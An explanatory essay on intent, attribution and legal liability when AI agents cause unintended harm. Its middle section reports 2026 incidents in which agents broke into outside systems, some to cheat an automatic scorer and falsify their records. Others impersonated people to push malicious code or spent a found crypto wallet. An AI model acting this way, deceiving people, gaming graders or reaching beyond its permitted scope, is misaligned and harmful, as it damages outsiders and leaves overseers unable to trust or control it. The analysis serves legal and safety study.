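# Attribution, deterrence and liability when an AI agent causes harm that nobody intended

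## What intent does in security, criminal law and tort

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little step-by-step human direction. (In law, an "agent" is a person who acts for another.) When an AI agent breaks into a computer, people want to know who is behind it (attribution), have somebody answer or pay for it (liability), and discourage the next one (deterrence), as they do after any break-in.

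Security, criminal law and tort all developed around human wrongdoers, but they rely to very different degrees on intent, meaning what the person behind an act was trying to bring about. That became a practical problem in 2026, when AI agents got into outsiders' systems while working on tasks their operators had given them. Perhaps the clearest example, according to *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, came from OpenAI. Models in an internal test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and apparently no malicious person had started it. Such conduct can fairly be called "attack-like", because it would count as an attack if a person had done it deliberately.

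### One set of logs, three histories

Suppose a company keeps its drug trial results on a server. One night the server's logs record a login from a rented cloud machine with an employee's valid password. The visitor lists the folders, finds a second password in a configuration file, uses it to open the database and copies 40,000 rows. The visitor disconnects after eleven minutes, leaving everything working.

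Perhaps the visitor was a thief, who bought the password and has a buyer for the data.

Or she was a penetration tester, someone organisations pay to attack their own systems and report the security flaws. A hospital hired her to test its network. She came across the password on a hospital machine, tried it, and ended up on a server that belonged to the drug company and that her contract didn't mention.

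Suppose a university group tells an AI agent to collect and summarise trial results on a class of drugs. The agent finds the password to a server in a file that somebody put online by mistake, logs in, takes the data and writes a good summary. The university group is the agent's deployer, the one who sets it to work, and the company that trained the underlying model is its developer. Nobody at either organisation had heard of the server.

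The logs are identical in all three cases, down to the second. Real cases never match this closely, but here the match means that any difference between the cases lies outside the logs, and much of it is in somebody's state of mind.

### Who did it

Attribution means establishing which machine, person, organisation or state is behind an act. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes a process that runs from narrow technical questions (how did the intruder get in?) to broad ones (who is responsible, and why?), with uncertainty growing along the way. Intent helps with the broad questions because it shortens the list of suspects. Stolen card numbers suggest organised criminals, stolen product designs suggest competitors in countries that practise economic espionage, and stolen papers on military strategy suggest an intelligence agency. The code behind one operation, Ouroboros,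 contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which leaves little doubt about what its operators were looking for.

The form of the damage is also a clue. A saboteur generally wants to do as much direct damage as possible, while a spy wants to do none, to stay unnoticed and collect more later. When a state may be working through a proxy group, analysts often ask who benefits. *Honing Cyber Attribution*, an article in Columbia University's Journal of International Affairs, describes such efforts as largely subjective.

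An investigator reading the drug company's logs might ask who would want unpublished trial results, and list some rivals, perhaps a few stock traders, perhaps a foreign government. That list is good if the visitor was the thief. If it was the tester, the list is wrong, though the hospital's contract and a phone call should clear things up. If it was the AI agent, everyone on the list is innocent, and the university group won't be on it because it never meant to target the company. It is useful in every case to ask who rented the cloud machine, who paid for it and what else came from it that night, because the answers don't depend on anyone's motive.

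Rid and Buchanan allow for accidental damage. Intruders who don't know a network's layout can break things while looking around, so a minor power cut might be a warning, a failed attempt at something bigger, or a mistake during reconnaissance. But even an intruder who made that mistake meant to enter the network, and Rid and Buchanan's scheme has no obvious place for an intrusion that nobody intended.

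### How bad it was

A crime usually has an external part, the conduct and its results, and a mental part, which lawyers call the fault element or *mens rea*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* gives the example of theft in English law, where taking someone's property is theft only if the taker acts dishonestly and means to deprive the owner of it permanently. People who aren't lawyers also distinguish intended harm from accidental harm, and Holmes wrote in *The Common Law* (1881) that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked".

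In *Four Functions of Mens Rea*, Chan and Simester (2011) distinguish two roles that a person's state of mind can play. If a man breaks someone's arm, the harm is bad whatever he intended, and his state of mind helps determine how much to blame him. If he picks up a glass of beer from a bar counter, he does nothing wrong unless he acts dishonestly and intends to deprive the owner of it. In that case, his intent makes the act a wrong. Computer access is more like the beer case. Logging in with a valid password and copying a file can be ordinary office work or a wrong, depending on who had permission and what they knew about it.

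American lawyers grade the mental part with the vocabulary of the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state legislatures. It offers them four defined terms in place of old ones like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which, as Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains, had no fixed meaning. Pennsylvania enacted the scheme almost word for word, with "intentionally" in place of "purposely", in the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability*. The levels run from most to least blameworthy:

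| Level | State of mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It is the person's conscious object to do the act or cause the result | A man logs in with a stolen password in order to copy patient records |
| Knowledge | The person is aware of the relevant facts, or practically certain that the result will follow, even if he doesn't want it | An administrator copies a clinic's database without permission, well aware that this will crash the booking system |
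| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A tester suspects that some addresses on her list belong to another firm, and attacks them all anyway |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk, but isn't | A tester works from a two-year-old list of addresses, and it never occurs to her that some have changed hands |

Recklessness differs from negligence in that the person is aware of the risk. Both require a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so criminal negligence under the Code requires more than the ordinary carelessness that can make someone liable in a civil case. If a statute doesn't specify a state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is stricter than that default. Alston & Bird describes it as requiring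 proof that the defendant acted knowingly or, for some offences, intentionally.

So a prosecutor with the drug company's logs wants to know what a particular person knew about permission at the time of the login. The thief is an easy case, but the tester's depends on what she was thinking. If she realised that the server was someone else's and carried on, she acted knowingly. If she wondered and didn't check, she was probably reckless. If the question never occurred to her, she was negligent at most.

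A prosecutor first has to find a person to charge. The Code defines an act as a bodily movement, and its "person" covers human beings and, where relevant, corporations and associations. An AI agent's login fits neither definition, so the prosecutor has to look at the researcher who typed in the task, or the people who trained the model, and what they knew at the time. If the researcher had watched the agent take passwords it happened to find the week before, there is a case for recklessness. If she hadn't, and had no other warning, the case is very weak. Alston & Bird reaches much the same conclusion, that intent is hard to prove where the conduct really emerged from the agent, and easier where an operator ignored earlier warnings or disabled safety controls.

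Intent can affect which crime a human security tester is charged with. In September 2019 police in Iowa arrested Justin Wynn and Gary De Mercurio, who worked for the security firm Coalfire Labs, for breaking into the Dallas County Courthouse. The state's judicial branch had hired the firm to do so. Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (2020) attributes the incident to a miscommunication between the judicial branch and local law enforcement. The men were first charged with third-degree burglary, a felony, and possession of burglary tools. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespass, a misdemeanour, and both men were cleared in January 2020. Burglary traditionally requires that the intruder intend to commit a further crime inside, and trespass doesn't, so prosecutors were mainly dropping the allegation of that intent. In *Settlement in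 DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, their lawyer, Diaz (2026), put the settlement of their lawsuit at $600,000. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*, De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) maintain that they had authorisation from day one.

In May 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not bring computer break-in charges over good-faith security research, which means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw. *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (Crowell & Moring, 2022) reports that the test includes what the defendant "intended". The policy might well protect the tester who strayed onto the wrong server. It does not help the university group, which intended no security research. The group's better defence is that it never intended to access the server.

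### Whom a threat can reach

Blame is a response to what someone has already done, but deterrence has to work beforehand, by giving someone a reason not to act. Chan and Simester stress that this reason is supposed to come from the threat of punishment, which has already failed by the time a court punishes anyone.

Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) lists cases in which a threat cannot work, and several of them fit the innocent intruder. A person may not intend the act, and so not know that he is about to do it. He may know what he is doing but not the circumstances that make it harmful, like the researcher who knows that she is starting an AI agent but not that it will log in to a stranger's database. Or he may wrongly suppose that some further circumstance makes the act all right, like the tester who believes that the server belongs to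 the hospital. A law against break-ins cannot deter the researcher, however severe the penalty, because she doesn't know that her agent will commit one. Identifying the people whom a threat could have influenced is the third use of intent, after finding suspects and grading blame.

I'd be a mistake to conclude that no threat can influence the researcher, though.

Bentham's argument concerns the break-in itself, but the person who ran the agent had already chosen to run it, what to let it access and whether to watch it. The law can threaten consequences for those choices. Chan and Simester explain how the level of fault a law requires determines how much it prohibits. In her case, if the law forbids only *knowingly* causing unauthorised access, she has to stop when she is sure it will happen. If recklessness is enough, she has to stop when she suspects it will. If negligence is enough, she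 has to check first. Under strict liability, where neither intent nor carelessness matters, she can be certain of avoiding liability only by not running the agent. Each stricter standard protects more victims and leaves everyone else less freedom. How strongly people and companies respond to such threats is a question for economics.

The legal philosopher John Gardner, whom Chan and Simester discuss, argued that it is unfair for criminal law to take people by surprise. If someone turns on an oven and unexpectedly blows all the fuses, he thought, that should not be a crime. On his view, a criminal wrongdoer must intend, or be aware of, at least one feature that makes the act wrong. Chan and Simester find this too strong. They argue that liability for negligence is reasonably predictable and that victims also have an interest in not being surprised, so adequate notice should be enough, especially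 where the activity is obviously dangerous. Asking an AI agent for a literature summary looks a lot like turning on the oven, much more so than giving one hacking tools and an internet connection.

Companies may be a special case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that fining a corporation for breaking a safety rule has none of the destructive effects of imprisoning a person. It also notes that dropping the fault requirement may deter better, because violators find it harder to escape conviction. Whether that justifies convicting the blameless is still disputed.

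### Who pays

The drug company's lawyer can ignore most of this because her client wants money. Her field is tort, the part of civil law that lets people sue over wrongs such as careless injury, deceit or interference with property. *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains how tort differs from criminal law. The injured party brings the case, and the state need not be involved. The usual remedy is damages paid to the injured party, or sometimes an order to stop. The plaintiff has to show only that her version is more probable than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

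The same act can be both a crime and a tort, and avoiding liability for one doesn't rule out liability for the other. The Justice Department's leniency towards security researchers does not affect civil claims under the hacking statute, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, so a tester whom prosecutors would not charge can still be sued.

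The lawyer has three options. One is to prove an intentional wrong, which works against the thief if he can be found and has the money to pay damages.

Another is negligence, which depends little on what the defendant was thinking. In the leading case, a farmer's hayrick was at risk of catching fire by itself. He tried to reduce the risk, made it worse, and burned down his neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his honest best but still held him liable, because the standard was the care that a reasonable person would have taken. So the lawyer would ask whether a reasonable tester would have checked who owned the server. In a claim against the university group, she would ask whether a reasonable deployer would have let an AI agent use any password it found, and in a claim against the developer, she would ask a similar question about how it trained and tested the model.

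The last route is strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or carelessness. Holmes gives the example of a man who keeps an animal he knows to be fierce. If it escapes and does damage, he is liable even if he can prove the escape was not his fault.

Vicarious liability, by contrast, makes one party pay for a wrong that another committed. In Holmes's example, a baker's man runs somebody down with the cart while making deliveries, and the baker has to pay however carefully he chose his driver. The tester's employer is in the baker's position. The university group, which used an AI agent, may not be, because the baker pays for something his driver did wrong, and it is far from clear that software can commit a wrong in the legal sense.

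### Harm that nobody meant

These civil rules are ordinary. Witt writes in *Strict Liability and Negligence* that the great majority of tort cases in the courts concern accidents. According to Holmes, the English law of personal injury first covered deliberate violence, then harms that the defendant had foreseen but not intended, and only later harms that he hadn't foreseen.

Harm done by animals and objects has a stranger history. In Exodus, an ox that gores someone to death is to be stoned, and its owner goes free. Early Roman law gave the owner of a harmful animal a choice between surrendering it and paying for the damage. In England, into the nineteenth century, an indictment for homicide had to state the value of the object that caused the death, so that the Crown could claim it. Holmes thought that these rules began as revenge on the offending thing, and that payment came in as a way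 for the owner to buy the revenge off. Compensation as the main point arrived later. (OpenAI decommissioned the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, which the authors of Exodus would have understood, but retiring a model doesn't pay anyone's repair bill.)

The law can still apply to a harm that nobody intended. Lack of intent rules out intentional torts and crimes that require purpose or knowledge, and it prevents investigators from reasoning from motive to suspect, as they usually do. Recklessness and negligence can still apply if a person noticed the risk or should have. Investigators can still trace the rented machine, and strict liability is still available, as are the minor offences that the *Model Penal Code* calls violations, which generally need no proof of fault.

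Even the rules in that last group, which seem to do without a state of mind, often rely on one at an earlier stage or in another person. Holmes's animal had *known* ferocious habits, and his baker was liable for a driver who had done wrong. For an AI agent, the earlier state of mind is what its developer and deployer knew about how such systems behave when a password is left within their reach.

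## Intrusions by AI agents in 2026

In 2026, developers and deployers learned a good deal about unintended harm by AI agents, mostly from four cases. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, were running their own models, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, was running models from both. In three of the cases, the agents were taking a hacking test. In the fourth, an agent was researching health spending. The agents broke into systems, or tried to, by ordinary means such as using exposed passwords, exploiting software flaws and, in the AISI case, lying to people.

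### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. Each agent was instructed to use one particular flaw and warned that any other approach would count as a failure.

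According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from dangerous hacking, to find out the most they could do. The agents also lacked the standing instructions that come with the commercial product. When OpenAI later restored those instructions and the product's surrounding software, it found that the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall more than a hundredfold.

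The agents reached the internet and contacted each other, although they were not supposed to do either. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The Decoder reports a total of roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

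OpenAI says the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already generate correct answers within hours of setting up the message board, and that they went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automatic scorer worked. The agents expected the scorer to read their records and disqualify any answer they had obtained improperly, but it made no such check. This account explains why agents that already had the answers would go to so much trouble. Its weakness is that the three researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test, not to harm Hugging Face.

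The agents also knew where they were. Wijk and colleagues report that they realised the attack was unethical and outside the task, but joined in because it might help them and their "peers" to cheat. Of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly took part.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. OpenAI later reported that the intruder had also reached four private code repositories. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and hire outside forensic specialists. The Decoder reported that credentials on four other platforms were also compromised.

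### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a model got into the real systems of an outside organisation. The six runs affected three organisations, one of them four times.

The task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models had their normal safety training but ran without the usual filters and monitoring. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where to look. But the machines were online, because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the setup.

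The three models reacted differently. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name, and attacked that company instead. It took credentials and got access to a database with several hundred rows of real data, which Anthropic considers the most serious harm of the three incidents. The model eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but this did not make it stop in any of them. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

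Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model had noted that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet wasn't real, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

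The last model, which was unreleased, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later determined that the machine was not part of the exercise and stopped.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, some weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. Nobody had asked it to hack anything. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the episode from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

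OpenAI told the agency that runs Australia's Medicare about the intrusion in September. OpenAI said the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted any data. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian government confirmed the agent accessed both public and non-public files. Three other government systems may also have been affected, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

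OpenAI's notice to the agency focused on what the agent had reached. A similar case gives a better idea of how such an agent may see its situation. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after the site had blocked its request. The agent questioned several times in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, but carried on each time.

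That case comes from a list that OpenAI began publishing on 16 September, when *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour. By 16 October the list had 19 cases. Forlini notes that the earliest dates from January and the latest from 6 October, with most from May or June. Not all of them are break-ins; in the October case, a model that OpenAI was using to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports. The list may well grow, because OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' use of the internet in late September, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026).

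### The AI Security Institute

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, using seven models, in which agents had to break into a simulated network and find something hidden there, such as a protected piece of data. Like the developers, AISI had switched off the filters against hacking. Unlike them, it had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, to give them what a capable human attacker would have. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. It also had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, according to the legal news service Out-Law, which cites the institute's longer technical report.

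In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several other people, and used these fake identities to press a maintainer to accept the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies the person who raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas. The agent responded by trying to cover its tracks and used another fake account to discredit him. The maintainer refused the code.

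AISI can't say when the agent understood it was dealing with the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. Andrew Yoon, a researcher at the non-profit CivAI, is more confident; according to AAP, he thinks the model apparently knew its target was a real person. The agent's conduct alone doesn't settle the question, because an agent that took the maintainer for a scripted character would have had the same reason to lie.

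The institute found no real-world harm, though it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

| Case | Task | Missing safeguards | What the agents did | What they took the situation to be | Harm found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Hacking exercises, some of them apparently impossible | Hacking filters, standing instructions | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face to help them cheat | Real, and outside the task | Internal data, credentials and private code taken or exposed |
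| Anthropic, from April | Capture-the-flag on a fictional network | Filters and monitoring; machines online by mistake | Broke into three organisations in six of 141,006 runs | A simulation, at least at first | Credentials taken, several hundred rows of data reached, malicious package run on 15 systems |
| OpenAI and Medicare, June | Research on medical spending | Safeguards typical of public models | Got into a statistics portal and read non-public files | Unclear | No evidence of access to patient records |
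| AISI, July | Break into a simulated network | Filters and live monitoring; internet open on purpose | 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs | Unclear; AISI calls the evidence mixed | None found |

### Mistake, cheating and persistence

All these agents went somewhere they shouldn't have, but not for the same reason.

Anthropic's models had permission to attack anything in the simulation, and at first they mistook real companies for part of it. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular knew that the machines were online. Anthropic therefore argues that the incidents were closer to a failure of the test setup than a failure of the models. That seems fair for the early part of each run, but it is much less convincing for Opus 4.7 after it had recognised a real company and kept going. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 went to unacceptable lengths to publish its package,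 whatever it believed about its surroundings.

The Hugging Face agents knew they were outside the task, so their behavior needs another explanation. OpenAI attributes it to reward hacking, which is getting a high score by a route the developers did not intend. Reward hacking comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader misses a cheat and scores it well, the model becomes more likely to cheat again.

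When OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved, it found cases where they had been rewarded for cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to access the original and copied it exactly. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp but had no tool for setting one, so it took control of the machine and changed the time. This sort of probing became more common during a training run that fed into the research prototype. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whom Forlini quotes, thinks the same problem is behind the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that when the scoring program doesn't detect the cheating, it gives the reward anyway.

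Impossible exercises made matters worse. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 exercises (about 22%). Yet 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board came from that group, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Many of these agents looked for ways to hide their cheating instead of giving up and failing, as an honest agent would have. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents whose records they studied showed a clear interest in falsifying those records. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not a person.

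Impossible tasks can't fully explain why agents went out of bounds. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but other agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

An agent can also recognise a boundary and continue past it without cheating. Opus 4.7 had instructions to break into a company as part of an exercise, and it kept doing so after recognising that the company was real. The agent that copied the software, by contrast, cheated without affecting anyone outside OpenAI. In one of the clearest examples of persistence, an OpenAI model came across somebody's cryptocurrency wallet during a test. Forlini reports that the model questioned whether it had permission to use the money, reasoned that anybody could steal it anyway, and spent some.

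Developers are partly aiming for persistence, because a model that gives up easily is not much use on a long task. OpenAI found that the longer an agent worked on an exercise, the more likely it was to end up on the message board. Ordinary users can run into a milder form of the problem. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) describes a man who asked his AI assistant to book a gym class. The assistant booked him in weeks further ahead than the gym was supposed to allow, and removed a stranger from a waiting list to move him up.

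Agents do not always press on. Anthropic's unreleased model stopped by itself, though later than the company would have liked. It was also the newest of the three models, which Anthropic finds mildly encouraging, but three accidents without experimental controls are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

### Whether there was a motivated actor

These cases can be described as hacking without a motivated actor. Alston & Bird's advisory comes close to describing the Hugging Face intrusion this way. OpenAI calls its models' actions unintended, and Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

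Hugging Face had expected to find someone behind the intrusion. Its first statement refers repeatedly to "the attacker", and according to Open Forum's *Running amok*, the company initially suspected a deliberate attack by another AI lab, presumably a Chinese one. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said on television that people associate cyberattacks with nation states and hacker groups. "We don't think about a company like OpenAI," he added, as quoted by Tuquero.

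Critics object to the idea that nobody was behind the intrusions, because people chose to remove the safeguards. When AISI published its report, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" with the safety filters turned off, attributing the attack to the institute rather than the model. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together quite different failures, but that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of the cases. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler also distinguishes between the failures, but says they all involve a familiar legal situation in which an actor under somebody's authority does something to an outsider.

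Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, told Scientific American that AISI's experiment was "good science and reasonable practice", although he thinks purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Testers need to find out how dangerous a model is before its public release, and a test with the filters on would mostly measure how well the filters work.

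Out-Law reports that some commentators suspect a publicity stunt. That would supply the missing motive, but it fits the facts badly. OpenAI connected its models to the intrusion only after Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement, and the incident led to a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general.

The critics make a stronger case about the testing than about the break-ins. There is no sign that anybody wanted Hugging Face or Medicare hacked, so a search for a person with that motive would find no one. But people at OpenAI deliberately chose a very persistent model and a test without filters. AISI opened the internet connection deliberately, Anthropic left it open by mistake, and OpenAI tried to keep the Hugging Face agents offline but failed. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing, according to Forlini, a precaution it could also have taken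 before June.

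## Whether an AI agent can have intent of its own

Nobody at OpenAI wanted Hugging Face hacked, but about 700 AI agents worked on hacking it over two and a half days, and it is natural to say that they were trying to do so. However, the Australian lawyer Blaine Hattie argues in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that software without legal personality "cannot hold intent or knowledge at all". To convict anyone, prosecutors would have to show that the person or company behind the agent was at fault, which he expects to be very difficult.

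Having intent doesn't obviously require legal personality, though Hattie is surely right about whom a prosecutor can charge. Ashton (2021) notes in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* that New Caledonian crows make hooks out of sticks to pull grubs from trees, and out of wire in experiments. A crow, like an AI agent, isn't a legal person, but it is plainly trying to get the grub. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) separate "status", whether something is a legal person, from "attribution", whether the law should treat its conduct as intentional for a particular purpose.

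### Judging the people instead

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would judge the people who use the machine rather than the machine itself. They start from the reasons the law sometimes requires proof of what a defendant was actually thinking. The best reason, in their view, is to protect liberty. If newspapers had to pay for every honest mistake about a politician, they would print less, so American law makes public figures who sue for defamation prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the possibility. A program has no liberty to protect, and the threat of a lawsuit can't deter it from speaking. Ayres and Balkin therefore see no reason to require proof of an actual state of mind, and would measure conduct against an objective standard, usually what a reasonable person would do.

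That standard would bind the people who design, maintain and use the program. Even where someone acting in person would be liable only if they acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, someone acting through AI would have to take reasonable care, because nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with an artificial one. In the case of the university group, a court would ask only whether the group had taken reasonable care, regardless of its agent's goal.

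Although Ayres and Balkin titled their paper "The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions", they also want the law to presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. This presumption is a legal fiction for rules that require intent.

The argument from liberty is the weak point in Ayres and Balkin's proposal. Even if the program can't be frightened, the researcher who runs it can be, and she is the one who would go to prison. If carelessness were enough for a crime that otherwise requires knowledge, a court could convict her of deliberate hacking because she was sloppy. The proposal is much more attractive for defamation and copyright, the areas Ayres and Balkin work through, where the usual penalty is money.

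At least one court has looked to a programmer's knowledge when programs made the disputed trades. Ashton describes the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2*. After a software failure, a cryptocurrency exchange closed some customers' positions at about 250 times the going rate, to the benefit of a trading firm whose program had offered that price. The exchange cancelled the trades, and the dispute depended on whether the trading firm had known that the other side was making a mistake. The court asked what the firm's programmer had known when he set the price nine months earlier. It could do this because the programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. This approach works badly for an agent that learned its behaviour in training. No programmer wrote an instruction to attack Hugging Face, so a court could not ask what a programmer knew when writing it.

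### A test based on what the agent would have done

Computer scientists have tried to define intent without assuming anything about consciousness. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he wouldn't light the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

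In symbols, if *a* is the action taken, *a′* an alternative and *o* the outcome, the agent intended *o* when

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *o* guaranteed)

where EU is expected utility, the average value of the possible results to the agent, weighted by their probability.

Suppose an agent breaks into a server to get the answers to a test. Passing is worth 10 points to it, and breaking in takes 1 point of effort. Its chance of passing is 90% with the answers and 20% without them, so breaking in is worth 8 points (90% of 10, minus 1) and honest work is worth 2. The table shows the value of honest work when some outcome of the break-in is guaranteed anyway.

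| Guaranteed without a break-in | Value of honest work | Did the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | |
| Access to the server | 9 | Yes, as a means |
| The answers | 9 | Yes, as a means |
| The victim has to replace its passwords | 2 | No |

An agent can also act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. The full definition therefore covers groups of outcomes, provided that each outcome in the group is needed to make the alternative as good.

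OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to the agents wanting the answers, while Wijk and colleagues attribute it mainly to the agents wanting clues about the scorer. The same test helps to choose between these explanations. An agent that still attacks when it can already produce the answers isn't attacking for the answers alone, so the test supports Wijk and colleagues' explanation.

The victim's trouble counts as unintended under Ward and colleagues' definition, but that definition covers only *direct* intent, and the law often goes further. Ashton gives the example of a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He doesn't want the passengers to die, but he knows that they almost certainly will if the bomb goes off. English law can treat this as "oblique" intent, which roughly matches knowledge in the *Model Penal Code*. This applies even if the bomb is unreliable, because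 the test is how certain the deaths are if his plan succeeds. By that standard, an agent that steals a company's passwords also intends the company to have to replace them if it is practically certain that this will happen, but not if it never considers the company's position.

Ashton's definition of direct intent is also broader than Ward and colleagues'. An agent can meet it by aiming at a result, or by passing over an alternative that it could see was less likely to cause that result. Taken literally, the definition implies that a commuter who drives when she could have taken the train intends any crash she has. Ashton defends it as a description of how courts reason about a man who aims a loaded gun at someone's head and fires. But an AI agent nearly always has a safer option, such as stopping, so the definition would count almost every foreseeable harm as intended.

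Gervais and Nay also call intent "functional", but they mean its function in the law. They point out that courts have long relied on intentions that nobody proved anyone had. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 American case, a man had to sell his farm even though he said he had agreed as a joke, because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. For AI, they suggest that courts consider how independently a system acted, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting was. Some of these are good reasons to help a victim but poor evidence of intent. For example, the vulnerability of hospital patients doesn't show that an agent working there has more intent than one in an accounts department.

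None of these definitions settles whether an agent intends to gain access without permission. A password freely given by the server's owner would have worked just as well for the test-taking agent as a stolen one. The agent intends to gain access, and it may or may not know that it lacks permission.

### What a court could infer

Courts usually infer what people intended from what they did. Gervais and Nay argue that AI agents now behave in ways that would support such an inference about a person. In 50 trials, they told an agent to build a small web server and sabotaged the work with missing components, permission errors and corrupted settings. The agent sometimes gave up, but never switched to a different goal and rarely just repeated a failed command. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that weren't in their instructions.

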